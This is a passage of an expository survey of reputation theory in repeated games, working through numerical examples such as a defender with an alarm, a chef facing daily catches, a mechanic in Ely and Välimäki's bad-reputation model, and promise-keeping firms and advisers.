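The same argument about exchanges also limits how much the player can earn. At any record that can arise in equilibrium, the strategic player must follow a cyclically monotone policy, this time with ties allowed. Otherwise it could rearrange its actions to earn more today without changing its future. Luo and Wolitzky point out that this is true in any repeated game with such hidden signals, with or without commitment types and with any number of long-run players.

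Their Proposition 5 turns this into an upper bound. Suppose observers are nearly certain that the player is strategic, and the set of cyclically monotone policies is the same however observers respond. Then no equilibrium gives the player much more than the best it could earn by committing to a policy in that set. The bound holds for every δ, so it applies however patient the player is.

A defender with x = 0.8 has x + y = 1.1. Whatever it does, it fights at least as often without an alarm as after one, so attacking never makes a fight more likely. Challengers who are sure that the defender is strategic always attack. A challenger stays peaceful only if the probability of the deterrence type is at least 62.5 per cent. If that probability starts at 1 per cent and the defender is strategic, Bayes' rule implies that the chance of it being at least 62.5 per cent in any given period is at most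 0.6 per cent. The defender's payoff is therefore at most 0.373 in any equilibrium, barely above its minmax payoff of 0.37.

The defender can't simply imitate the deterrence type until challengers are convinced. If a long record of fighting convinced them, every strategic defender would want such a record, and would lose less by building it through fights when there was no alarm. The record would then no longer show that the defender responds to attacks.

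When x is 0.5, the upper bound is close to the lower one. The defender's best monotone policy is to fight after only 62.5 per cent of alarms, which is just enough to deter challengers and lets it avoid some fights. This policy would give it a payoff of 0.911. If commitment is rare but the defender is patient enough, its payoff therefore lies between about 0.90 and 0.91 in every equilibrium.

### A chef who sees the day's catch

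The deterrence game has private values because challengers care only about whether the defender fights. Luo and Wolitzky's second example, adapted from Pei's product choice game, has interdependent values. Each morning, a chef sees whether the catch is good or bad. Both are equally likely, and each day's catch is independent of the others. The chef then chooses high or low effort, while a customer who hasn't seen the catch decides whether to trust the restaurant. Customers know the restaurant's past effort but not how good the fish was. The chef's payoff is listed first.

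| | Good catch, customer trusts | Good catch, customer stays away | Bad catch, customer trusts | Bad catch, customer stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1 − w, −1 | −1 − z, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both w and z are above −1, so low effort is always better for the chef on any given day. The customer enjoys the meal only if the fish is good and the chef cooks it carefully.

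The chef's best pure policy is to work hard only when the catch is good. Trusting such a chef is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ to a customer, and the chef earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 3/2. But the record shows only that the chef worked hard on half of all days. A chef who worked hard on half of the days at random would have the same record, and trusting that chef would be worth −¼. Staying away is therefore a 0-confirmed best response, and the older bound is −½, which is below the minmax payoff of 0.

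High effort lowers the chef's payoff by 1 when the catch is good. When the catch is bad, it lowers the payoff by 1 + w if the customer trusts the restaurant and by 1 + z if she stays away. Moving a day of high effort from a bad catch to a good one therefore raises the chef's payoff by w if the customer trusts the restaurant and by z if she stays away. If w and z are both positive, the chef gains in either case, the desired policy is monotone, and a patient chef secures 3/2. If the prior probability of a chef committed to this policy is 1 per cent and there are no other commitment types, the expected number of refusals is at most 78, by the same calculation as for the defender. The chef then gets at least 1.35 at δ = 0.999.

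If w is positive and z is negative, the chef would rather work on good days if customers trust the restaurant, and on bad days if they stay away. Luo and Wolitzky's results do not cover this case or the one with the signs reversed. The defender did not have this problem, because no second observer was choosing a response at the same time.

If w and z are both negative, the chef prefers to save hard work for bad fish. Luo and Wolitzky show that, for any given δ, the chef's lowest equilibrium payoff falls to 0 as commitment becomes rare. Their discussion also describes the chef as limited to the minmax payoff, but this doesn't follow for every equilibrium with the payoffs in the table, because customers would also gain ½ from trusting a chef who always works hard. That policy is monotone under either ranking. Without any commitment types, a patient chef could follow it in equilibrium and earn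 1 − w/2, which is 1.25 if w is −½. For that w, Proposition 5 puts the upper limit at about 1.42 when commitment is rare.

The stronger conclusion would hold if customers lost more than 2, instead of 1, from a carefully cooked bad fish, say because the sauce hid the smell and they ate more of it. They would then stay away from any chef who worked hard at least as often on bad days as on good ones, including one who always worked hard. With rare commitment types, the chef would get about 0 in every equilibrium, just as the defender gets about its minmax payoff when x + y is above 1.

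### Fixed, fresh and slowly changing states

Luo and Wolitzky note that their trust game agrees roughly with Pei's results for a state that never changes. In both models, the reputation is safe if high effort is relatively easier in the good state, and may fail if it is relatively harder. But the reason customers refuse is different. Past effort can make them doubt the product when its quality is fixed. If the state is new each day, past effort cannot change anyone's view of today's fish, and customers refuse because they doubt that the chef works on the right days.

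| | State fixed for the whole game (Pei) | State drawn afresh each period (Luo and Wolitzky) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at stake | An action, such as high effort | A mapping from signals to actions |
| Player's payoff | Supermodular, with higher actions always costly and higher responses always welcome | Supermodular in signal and action, or strict cyclical monotonicity of the policy |
| Observers' responses | Two | Any finite number |
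| Prior about the state | Must be optimistic for the player to secure the full payoff in general | No separate condition |

The odds of a good catch still matter in the last row. If only one day in four brought good fish, trusting a chef who worked on those days would be worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −¼, and customers would stay away. These odds lower the commitment payoff, which is what the chef could earn with a binding promise, but they don't open a gap between that payoff and what a reputation would secure. By contrast, Pei's results for lotteries show that such a gap can open when the state is fixed.

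Many real states lie between these two cases. Good fishing comes in spells, and an opponent that is hostile this month will probably be hostile next month. Suppose the catch is the same as the day before with probability 0.8. If customers know the chef works only on good days, they can infer yesterday's catch from yesterday's effort. After a good day, trust is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 to them. After a bad day, it is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so they stay away. The chef then earns 1.2 on average after good days and −0.2 after bad ones, or 0.5 overall. Even a binding promise to follow the policy would earn the chef only a third of what it earned when each day's catch was independent.

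Persistence also changes the test. A chef who works hard on good days now produces runs of high effort, unlike one who works hard on random days, so customers could detect some exchanges that they could not detect before. But the chef also has a new reason to work hard on a bad day, because doing so makes customers expect good fish tomorrow. Luo and Wolitzky's argument covers neither effect, because it relies on an exchange leaving the future unchanged.

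Mathewson (2026), in *Extending Marginal Reputation to Persistent Markovian States*, claims to extend the theorem to states that depend on the previous period's state. According to the manuscript, the original guarantee still holds if observers would respond the same way whatever the previous state was. If their response depends on it, the guarantee becomes an average over the possible previous states, like the 0.5 just calculated for the chef. The manuscript has not been peer reviewed, and there appears to be no reviewed theorem for slowly changing states, so the case is best treated as open.

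## Other fixed policies that observers may suspect

The guarantee for the defender with an alarm required that challengers suspect no other commitment type with the same record. Suspicions about other types hardly matter when customers see all past effort and care about nothing else. They matter much more when part of the policy is hidden or observers can opt out. A patient player may then lose some or all of its commitment payoff because observers suspect it of being a type it would never want to imitate.

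### Types with the same record

Luo and Wolitzky call a policy behaviourally confounded if some other commitment type would produce the same distribution of visible signals, given some response that observers could have reason to choose. The chef's policy would be confounded only by coincidence. The chef doesn't control how often the catch is good, so a chef who works hard on random days matches the desired record only by working hard on exactly half of them.

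The defender's case is worse because the challengers affect how often the alarm sounds when they choose whether to attack. If the alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, the deterrence policy leads to a fight in 10 per cent of periods when nobody attacks and in 90 per cent when everybody does. A type that fights at random, with any frequency from 10 to 90 per cent, therefore has the same record as the deterrence policy at some rate of attack. Challengers can rule out random fighting by a strategic defender, which would gain by moving its fights to periods with an alarm, but they cannot rule it out for a committed type.

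Suppose that g and l, which set the challengers' gain from an unpunished attack and their loss from an unprovoked fight, are both 0.5. Against the deterrence type, a challenger gets 0.85 from staying peaceful and 0.15 from attacking, so peace is better by 0.70. Against a random fighter, attacking is better by 0.50, whatever the frequency of fighting. A challenger who knows that she faces one of the two stays peaceful only if the deterrence type has a weight of at least 0.50/1.20, or about 42 per cent. This is the critical weight. For a rival that fights at random with probability 1 − p, Luo and Wolitzky give the general formula

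c = [pg + (1 − p)l] / [(2p − 1)(1 + g)].

Leaving strategic defenders aside for now, suppose that 800 of 1,000 committed defenders follow the deterrence policy and 200 fight at random in 90 per cent of periods. The first challenger stays peaceful, but false alarms lead 80 of the 800 deterrence types to fight, while 180 of the 200 random fighters also fight. After a fight, the probability that the defender is a deterrence type is therefore only 80/260, or 31 per cent, and the next challenger attacks. Once challengers attack, both types fight 90 per cent of the time, so the record no longer helps to tell them apart, the attacks continue, and a single false alarm in the first period can end deterrence permanently.

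Salience measures how well the prior protects a player from this. If w is the desired type's share of the weight on all the commitment types that may look the same, its salience is

β = (w − c) / (1 − c),

or 0 if that is negative. In the example, β is (0.80 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.66. One can get the same number by counting. At worst, all 200 random fighters end up with records that leave challengers at or below the critical weight. At most 143 deterrence types can share those records, since otherwise the weight would be above 42 per cent. The other 657 defenders have records that deter attacks.

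Luo and Wolitzky prove (Theorem 2) that if the policy is confound-defeating, a patient player gets at least β times its commitment payoff plus 1 − β times its payoff from the policy against the worst 0-confirmed best response. For the defender these payoffs are 0.9 and 0.1, so the bound is 0.63 instead of 0.9.

| Share of commitment weight on the deterrence type | Salience | Payoff secured |
|---|---|---|
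| 50% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 |

If the defender's minmax payoff is 0.37, as before, the bound in the first row is useless. The formula depends only on the shares, so the bound is the same whether one defender in ten or one in a million is committed, although the second case requires more patience.

The bound is also conservative. All 657 defenders with good records are deterrence types, so a defender that follows the policy ends up among them at least 657 times in 800, or 82 per cent of the time. That suggests a guarantee of about 0.76. The bound is probably looser still in Luo and Wolitzky's own example, where the rival fights at random in only 10 per cent of periods. That rival's record matches the deterrence type's only while nobody attacks, so any long run of attacks would distinguish the two.

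### The mechanic who must not replace engines

A suspected type can do more damage when observers can leave. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a mechanic who meets a new motorist in every period. Her car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. If she hires him, she gets u for the right repair and −w for the wrong one, where w is greater than u. If she doesn't hire him, both get 0. Later motorists see which repairs he did but not what the cars needed.

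An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, so he has no conflict of interest with them. If they were sure he was honest, they would always hire him, and he would always do the right repair. But they think he may be a bad mechanic who replaces every engine.

Let u be 1 and w be 2, and let the chance that he is bad be 1 per cent. An honest mechanic who does the right repairs replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad. Customers who expect honest mechanics to do the right repair will hire only if the chance of a bad one is at most two thirds. It reaches 56 per cent after seven engines in a row and 72 per cent after eight. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains how trade then unravels:

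1. After eight engines in a row, nobody hires the mechanic.
2. After seven, an honest mechanic may get a car that really needs an engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up instead, he gets −2 today but proves that he is not the bad type. Suppose that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved this. He then earns 1 in every later period, so he prefers the useless tune-up if δ is above 3/4.
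3. The next customer foresees this. An honest mechanic would give her a tune-up whatever her car needed, which is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ to her. A bad mechanic is also worth −½. She refuses.
4. Seven engines in a row are now enough to end his career, so the same reasoning applies after six, and so on back to the start. The first customer refuses too.

Wolitzky's proof also covers honest mechanics who do the right repair only some of the time. It starts from the highest level of suspicion at which anyone still hires the mechanic. Just below that level, one more engine replacement would raise suspicion past it and end his career. He would therefore rather do a tune-up, so no customer should hire him just below that level either.

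The second step relies on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic known to be honest. Without that assumption, the game has equilibria in which he gets some work, but Ely and Välimäki show that his payoff still falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. If a tune-up greatly improved his later chances of work, a patient mechanic would choose it too early, and customers would stay away for the reasons just given. He can therefore get very little work even after proving his honesty.

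The loss here arises because customers can see the mechanic's record, and suspicion alone would not cause it. *When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) mentions a comparison that Fudenberg and Kreps proposed in 1987, in which the prior stays the same but observers cannot see how the player has treated others. The mechanic would then have no reputation to build, so he would do the right repair, and hiring him would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × ½, or about 0.985, to every customer.

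Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that trade still breaks down when customers see only recent periods, as long as they see many of them. Bad signals lead some customers to stay away, which leads later customers to stay away, and so on. A very short memory avoids the problem, but only because customers then never learn enough to change their decisions.

Ely and Välimäki also find that the parties can avoid these losses when they all have long-run objectives, presumably because a returning customer can benefit from what she learns about the mechanic. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a related market in which a long-lived consumer relies on a recommender who may have no expertise, and this market can still break down. An uninformed recommender's concern for his reputation never benefits the consumer, and can end the relationship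 if it is strong enough.

### When a reputation is bad

Ely and colleagues identify the features of the mechanic's market that lead to the breakdown.

| Condition | In the mechanic's case |
|---|---|
| Observers can leave, and their leaving hides what the player would have done | Without a customer there is no repair to see |
| Observers take part only if they think certain friendly actions are likely enough | The right repair for each car |
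| Certain bad signals are more likely under an unfriendly policy than under any other | A new engine |
| For each friendly action that an equilibrium could sustain, some other action makes every bad signal less likely and every other signal more likely | A tune-up for every car |
| Leaving is the worst that observers can do to the player | The mechanic gets 0 |

If these conditions hold and friendly commitment types are rare enough relative to unfriendly ones, a patient player gets at most about what it gets when observers leave. In the published version, the last condition is unnecessary if the signals about the player's action can take only two values. The alternative action in the fourth row does not have to benefit the player today. The mechanic, for example, loses from a needless tune-up and chooses it only to avoid a bad signal.

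Good results can also raise suspicion. In another of Ely and colleagues' examples, a teacher can teach well or badly and can administer student evaluations honestly or manipulate them. Manipulated evaluations are always good. If students suspect a type who teaches badly and manipulates the results, good evaluations make them more suspicious. Students stay away because a teacher could show he is not this type by teaching badly and letting the poor evaluations through.

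The result does not apply when observers see the player's whole action whenever they take part. If motorists could see both what a car needed and what the mechanic did, he would only have to do one correct repair on a car that needed a tune-up. If they have only imperfect information about how well past repairs worked, the market still fails in the limit of patience, however precise that information is. But when the information is nearly perfect, Ely and colleagues' bound is very weak, so a mechanic with ordinary patience might still do well.

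Visible actions help even if observers want the player to randomise. Suppose a company will hire an auditor only if he might inspect either of its two divisions, and it suspects that he may always inspect the eastern one. At first, an honest auditor can mix between the divisions. After enough eastern inspections, the company's suspicion alone gives it enough reason to expect another, so he can inspect the western division and show that he does not always inspect the eastern one, without having lost the client. Ely and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind that gives the long-run player its best payoff in a game with the same structure.

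A mechanic could also build his reputation by giving customers money, which a bad type would not do. If he could give each customer enough to make hiring him worthwhile whatever repair he did, doing so at the start would show that he was not the bad type. A gift too small to change the customer's decision would not help.

### Adding good types

In the classic results, a small chance of a type committed to the best policy is enough. The obvious remedy for the mechanic is therefore to let customers suspect that he is committed to the right repair. With u = 1 and w = 2, this works if customers assign the committed honest type a probability above one third. They then hire the mechanic even if they expect a strategic one to do a tune-up on every car. A strategic mechanic can therefore do a tune-up in the first period, which proves that he is not bad, and earn 1 from then on.

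Ely and colleagues show that, for any fixed ratio of good to bad commitment types, the market still breaks down if both are rare enough. Even if good types were a hundred times as common as bad ones, a patient mechanic could earn almost nothing. Wolitzky points out that imitating the good type does not solve the mechanic's problem. When one more engine replacement would end his career, the good type would still replace an engine that needed it, but the strategic mechanic would prefer not to.

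The defender faces a less extreme requirement. Its bound rises in proportion to how far the deterrence type's share exceeds the critical weight, however rare commitment is overall. Luo and Wolitzky note this difference and attribute their more favourable result to what observers see after refusing.

### When observers cannot always leave

In Luo and Wolitzky's delegation game, clients who would rather not use the expert must still do so with small probability ε. For example, a motorist may break down next to the only garage for miles.

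This result applies to the mechanic. His payoff is supermodular, because a new engine is relatively better for a car that needs one, and the policy of always doing the right repair is monotone. A strategic mechanic who replaced half of the engines would therefore replace the half that needed it. If customers give some probability to a type committed to the right repair, and no other commitment type has the same record, a patient mechanic secures a payoff of 1. The type that replaces every engine doesn't prevent this, because its record is different. A type that chose repairs by tossing a coin would have the same record and would prevent it, unless the committed honest type was salient enough.

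Unlike in Ely and Välimäki's market, one more engine replacement does not end the mechanic's career. Customers may turn him away after a long run of replacements, but the occasional stranded motorist still needs him, and those repairs add to his record. If he keeps doing the right repair, about half of those repairs will be tune-ups, and the first tune-up rules out the bad type.

When customers would rather refuse but must hire him one time in 20, he needs roughly 20 times as many periods to produce the same evidence. For any given δ, the guarantee becomes worthless as ε approaches 0. The two results are therefore compatible, and a market where forced hiring is possible but very rare may behave more like Ely and Välimäki's.

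Wolitzky also describes a two-period model of advice by Stephen Morris, in which an adviser may share the listener's aims or may always want the same action. When both kinds of adviser care much more about the second period, neither conveys any information in the first, because each would otherwise give whichever recommendation was better for its reputation. Luo and Wolitzky note that in an infinitely repeated version, the adviser can secure the Stackelberg payoff if there is a possible Stackelberg type and a small cost of lying. The listener hears the advice even if she ignores it, so the record keeps growing. The cost of lying is needed because costless messages would fail the exchange test.

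### Where the suspected types come from

These examples strengthen an old objection to commitment types. Depending on which types a theorist includes, the defender's payoff can be 0.9 or much less, and the mechanic's can be 1 or almost nothing. The result depends on ratios between probabilities that nobody has measured. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that the literature has sometimes called such types "crazy".

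Some fixed policies are easy to explain as the choices of ordinary players with different payoffs. A type that always takes the same action may prefer that action in every period. Other policies, such as tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, are harder to explain this way. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Changing the payoffs of a single round can produce types that always cooperate or always defect, but not one that copies.

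The possibility that a player is committed to tit-for-tat has a large effect. Weinstein and Yildiz use a game in which two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, ordinary players defect throughout. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that if there is a small fixed probability that player 1 is committed to tit-for-tat, both ordinary players cooperate in all but a few rounds of a long game.

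Weinstein and Yildiz replace the committed player with a "twin" who may choose any plan and maximises the sum of his payoffs, but is uncertain about the payoffs in each round. Given his beliefs, tit-for-tat is his only rationalisable plan, the only one left after repeatedly discarding plans that are never a best response. To give him these beliefs, they add more types of both players. The twin considers these types unlikely, but believes his choice matters much only if he meets one of them, so he plans for that case.

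The added types can be very rare. If the tit-for-tat player had a probability of 1 per cent, the probabilities in the new game could be 98.9 per cent for ordinary players, just under 1 per cent for the twin, and about 0.1 per cent for all the added types together. Ordinary players face the same strategic situation as before. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the same replacement is possible for any committed plan in any finitely repeated game.

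The proof covers only games with a last period, whereas most of the guarantees above are for games without one. It also requires that players do not know their own payoffs, and Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how much of the result would hold if players did know them. Finally, the payoffs must be able to vary enough. If discarding dominated actions step by step leaves only one outcome of the one-period game, and everyone knows that the true payoffs are very close to the original ones, then players repeat that outcome in every period, however long the game is. The prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, so uncertainty about such small differences in payoffs creates no reputation in it.

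This result shows that commitment types need not be irrational, but it leaves open the objection that the theorist can pick them at will. If uncertainty about payoffs can justify any plan, it can justify the harmful types as well as the helpful ones.

Considering what would motivate each type may still help to judge how likely it is. The engine-replacing mechanic only has to make money on new engines, and Wolitzky notes that the unravelling argument also works for a strategic bad mechanic with this incentive. The deterrence type only has to care enough about retaliation. A defender that fights at random in 90 per cent of periods is harder to explain, since it would have to be indifferent between fighting and holding back after either signal, and then settle on that frequency for no particular reason. If challengers judged types by their motives, they would think this one unlikely, and the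 defender would secure nearly the full 0.9. But an army whose local commanders started fights for their own reasons might look much the same from outside.

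## What observers are told, see and remember

Each suspected type in the last section followed a fixed rule for acting. Observers may instead suspect that a player is a type that keeps its word, whatever it promises.

### Promising an action

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a firm whose cost of effort changes from day to day. Each day the firm sees its cost and tells the customer how hard it intends to work. It then chooses its effort while the customer decides whether to trust it. An honest firm is free to announce what it likes but then keeps its word if it can, whereas an opportunistic firm may break its word. Customers hear today's announcement and know on which past days the firm kept its word, but not what it announced or did on those days.

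In their example, the two costs are equally likely. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Low cost, customer trusts | Low cost, customer stays away | High cost, customer trusts | High cost, customer stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −3 | 0, 0 | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A firm known for always working would earn 1 on days when effort is cheap and −1 on days when it is expensive, for an average of 0. A firm known for keeping its word can promise high effort on cheap days and announce low effort on the others, when customers stay away, so it earns 0.5 on average. These customers care only about effort, and the firm tells them each day what it will be. Unlike the chef's customers, they don't have to figure out whether the firm works on the right days.

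The possibility that the firm is honest is not enough to secure this payoff. Suppose both types of firm always announce low effort, and a customer who hears a promise of high effort assumes it is a lie and stays away. An honest firm that made the promise would have to exert high effort without a customer. Its record would show only that it had kept its word, as every other firm's record does. So no firm makes the promise, and both types earn 0.

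This equilibrium disappears if each level of effort is sometimes impossible. A contractor may be too ill to do good work one day, and unable to cut corners on another because an inspector is watching. An honest firm that can only work hard has to announce high effort, so customers can no longer treat that promise as proof of dishonesty. A customer who still distrusts a promise must think an opportunistic firm is likely to break it. Each time the firm keeps a distrusted promise, the probability that it is honest rises, which limits the number of periods in which customers distrust it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm of either type then secures the payoff of its best pure policy.

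The firm must also almost always know what it will be able to do. Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses at newly acquired foreign operations wiped out the surplus. In the model, a firm that keeps its word whenever it can may still lose reputation on average if its promises are harder to keep than those honest firms usually make. The number of bad periods then has no upper limit, but their discounted share is small if the firm rarely misjudges what it can do.

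Customers may trust a firm less when they see more of its history, because if they know every past promise, they can judge whether an honest firm would have made it. To pass for honest, an opportunistic firm has to promise what honest firms promise, even though other promises may suit it better. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which only one action is feasible in a small share ε of periods, and customers think the firm is no more likely to be honest than opportunistic. The opportunistic firm's commitment payoff is 2 − ε/2, or 1.95 when ε is 0.1, but one equilibrium gives it only 1.75.

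A reputation for reporting costs truthfully would not replace a reputation for keeping promises. In the example, there is an equilibrium in which every firm shirks and customers stay away whatever firms report, because a firm that reports its costs truthfully can still shirk.

These results also assume that the firm cannot edit its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) considers a player who can erase past actions from its record and who may be an honest type that always takes the desired action and never erases anything. Even if observers think the player is very probably honest, an opportunistic player who expects to stay in the game long enough earns only about its minmax payoff.

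### Reporting private information

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of persuasion, a prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty and wants a conviction either way. The judge wants to convict only if guilt is more likely than not. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor could bind herself to a rule, she would recommend conviction for all the guilty and just under three sevenths of the innocent. Slightly more than half of those recommended for conviction would then be guilty, so the judge would follow her advice and convict almost 60 per cent of defendants, almost twice as many as if the prosecutor told the truth.

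Now suppose she can't bind herself, and each new judge knows her past recommendations but not who was guilty. A prosecutor who named 60 per cent of defendants at random would have the same record. Her policy fails the exchange test, as free talk always does, because she cares only about verdicts and loses nothing by moving a recommendation from a guilty defendant to an innocent one.

Luo and Wolitzky show that the problem is solved if the prosecutor slightly dislikes recommending that a judge convict an innocent person. She will then name the guilty first and use only what is left of her 60 per cent on the innocent. This makes her policy monotone, and a patient prosecutor secures almost her commitment payoff, under the usual conditions on commitment types. If her dislike of lying has a weight of 1 per cent in her payoff and convictions the other 99 per cent, the bound is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.01,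 or about 0.58. Like the defender's challengers, the judges have to infer from her payoffs that her recommendations track guilt, so her dislike of lying would not help her if they doubted it.

A cost of lying does not help with every policy. In another of Luo and Wolitzky's examples, two states are equally likely, and the sender gains only if the listener comes to believe the second state has probability one third or two thirds. Under her best policy, she sends each of two messages in both states, and no ranking of states and messages makes this policy monotone. If lying had a small cost, she would prefer to send each message in only one state. She could do this without changing how often she sent either message, but a listener who expected it would learn the state, and she would gain nothing.

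### Advisers who protect their name

The judges knew what the prosecutor wanted, but in Morris's (2001) *Political Correctness* the listener is unsure of the adviser's aims. In one interpretation, an investor asks a financial adviser about a risky asset. A good adviser shares the investor's aims, and a bad one always wants him to buy as much as possible. The investor later learns how the asset performed, then asks the same adviser about another one.

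Suppose the adviser's information is right 90 per cent of the time and the investor thinks she is good with probability 80 per cent. If good advisers reported what they knew and bad ones always said "buy", advice not to buy would prove that she was good. Advice to buy would lower the probability to 29 per cent if it turned out to be wrong, and to 78 per cent even if it was right. A good adviser who wants the investor to listen next time therefore has a reason to advise against buying an asset that she thinks he should buy.

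If good advisers care enough about the second decision, the first piece of advice contains no information. The more often good advisers avoid saying "buy", the more suspicious it looks, until bad advisers have no reason to say it either. The good adviser in this model wants a good reputation only so that her later advice will be useful to the investor.

The investor may still benefit from looking at the adviser's past. Bad advisers moderate their advice because he looks at it, and he learns something about whom to trust. Morris finds that either benefit can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

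### Whether the reputation lasts

The guarantees cover the payoff counted from the first period, and they hold even if the reputation later disappears. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when observers see only noisy signs of a player's conduct, the player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if the player's type were known.

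In the earlier example, a firm's reviews are good with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.6 if it shirks. Suppose that customers are 99 per cent sure the firm is committed to high effort and expect a strategic firm to shirk. One bad review lowers that probability only to 98 per cent, so shirking today barely harms the firm's reputation. But if the firm keeps shirking, it takes about 44 reviews on average for the probability to fall to one half.

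Customers must eventually become sure that a strategic firm is strategic. If they never did, they would still, after enough reviews, have learned everything that reviews could teach them. They would therefore expect the strategic firm to behave just like the committed one, and they would trust it. But a firm that could count on their trust whatever the next few reviews were would shirk. Its reviews would then be worse than a committed firm's, and customers would find out that it was strategic.

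This does not contradict the payoff guarantee, because the strategic firm will not use up its reputation if doing so would earn it much less than imitating the committed type. If δ is 0.999, everything after the first 5,000 periods has less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so losing its reputation after that hardly affects the firm's payoff. The loss does matter to customers who arrive later. They may know by then that the firm is strategic, and whether they trust it depends on which equilibrium of the game without types follows.

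Reputations can last under other conditions:

- If observers see conduct without error, a single lapse reveals a strategic player, so it can have good reason never to lapse.
- If the player's type can change, for example because a business may get a new owner, observers never become permanently certain. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a 2012 model of this kind by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, in which the payoff bound approaches the commitment payoff as changes become very rare. The bound in that model holds after every record, and not only at the start.
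- If quality is fixed and customers are pessimistic about it, the firms that work in Pei's product choice game keep working, as described earlier.
- Ekmekci and Vong have each designed rating systems under which a patient seller works in almost all periods, though only in some equilibrium.

Whether a reputation lasts can be judged by observers' beliefs in the distant future, by the player's payoff from any later date, or by how often the player takes the desired action. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* uses the third measure, weighted by the discount factor, because it determines how well customers do.

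### Customers with short memories

Many customers know only a firm's recent record. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* gives the example of eBay, which used to show how many positive and negative ratings a seller received in the last six months, but not their order. In the paper's model, each customer sees how often the firm worked and shirked in the last K periods. She doesn't know the order, or how long the firm has been in business.

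Even when customers remember this little, a patient firm secures its commitment payoff for any K of at least 1, provided that customers think it may be committed to high effort and that effort costs it less when they trust it than when they do not. A strategic firm that let a clean record lapse and later restored it would be shirking when customers trusted it more and working when they trusted it less, which is when effort costs it more. The paper shows that it therefore shirks on a clean record at most once in the whole game. A customer who sees a clean record and doesn't know the date thinks this is very unlikely to be that one occasion, so she trusts the firm.

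A longer memory can give the firm less reason to work. Suppose a customer gets 1 from trusting a firm that works and −0.8 from trusting one that shirks. If she doesn't trust it, she gets 0.8 when it works and 0 when it shirks. So she wants to trust the firm if the chance of shirking is at most one in five. Suppose also that a strategic firm shirks once every K periods. Once the game has run for a while, every customer sees exactly one lapse, so she knows the firm is strategic. But she doesn't know when the lapse occurred, so she puts the chance of another one today at about 1/K.

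If K is 3, this chance is one third, so she refuses. If K is 10, it is only one tenth, so she trusts the firm even though she knows it is strategic. The firm can then shirk in every tenth period without losing any customers, and it earns more than it would by always working. When memories are longer, more customers see each lapse, but each has less reason to punish it. The paper proves that customers do almost as well as possible in every equilibrium if and only if K is below a cutoff. Below that cutoff, the patient firm works in almost all periods. Li and Pei found that with full records it may work in as few as a third of them.

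### Customers who watch one another

The guarantee can disappear if customers also see what earlier customers chose. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies customers who see all earlier purchases but only the last K of the firm's actions. His model is meant for retail markets in developing countries, such as those for malaria drugs and milk powder, where formal records are poor and people can see where their neighbours shop. In games like the product choice game, he finds equilibria in which the firm gets only its minmax payoff, no matter how patient it is or how large K is.

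In his example, the firm earns 2 if it works and the customer trusts it, 3 if it shirks and the customer trusts it, −1 if it works and the customer doesn't trust it, and 0 otherwise. Each customer sees the firm's last action and the choices of all earlier customers. At first, customers mostly stay away and the firm mostly shirks. After a period in which the firm works, the next customer may trust it. Once one does, all later customers can see this, and from then on the firm works and customers trust it.

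In this equilibrium, the firm must be only just willing to work while customers stay away. A period of work costs it 1 today and might bring it 2 in every later period. A patient firm values those later payoffs so highly that a very small chance of getting them is enough to make it willing to work. By a rough calculation, the chance that high effort wins over the next customer is 1 in 200 when δ is 0.99 and 1 in 2,000 when δ is 0.999. The wait for the first trusting customer therefore grows in proportion to the firm's patience, and offsets the entire gain from her trust.

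The remedy depends on the kind of evidence. Pei shows that, with two levels of effort, the firm secures its commitment payoff if and only if each customer has some chance of seeing a signal of the firm's current effort that only high effort can produce. A regulator could provide such signals by inspecting a small share of products and certifying the good ones. A customer who sees a certificate buys, however pessimistic she was before, and later customers learn from her purchase even if they never see the certificate. Certificates that sellers can forge do not work in the same way, and neither do warnings about bad products, because a product without a warning may still be bad.

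### Reputations without committed players

*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) studies the case where everyone knows that no type of seller would resist every temptation. The seller has a positive cost of effort, which only she knows. If a buyer trusts her, she earns 1 by shirking and 1 minus her cost by working. Every type would therefore like to betray a trusting buyer, but types with lower costs would gain less from it.

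Let γ be the lowest chance of high effort at which buyers are willing to trust, c the seller's cost, and c₁ the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The most that a patient seller can earn in any equilibrium is

(1 − γc) × (1 − c₁) / (1 − γc₁).

The first factor is what she could earn with a binding promise to work with probability γ, and the rest is a discount that is the same for all types. The table gives the results for γ of one half and costs of 0.2 and 0.6.

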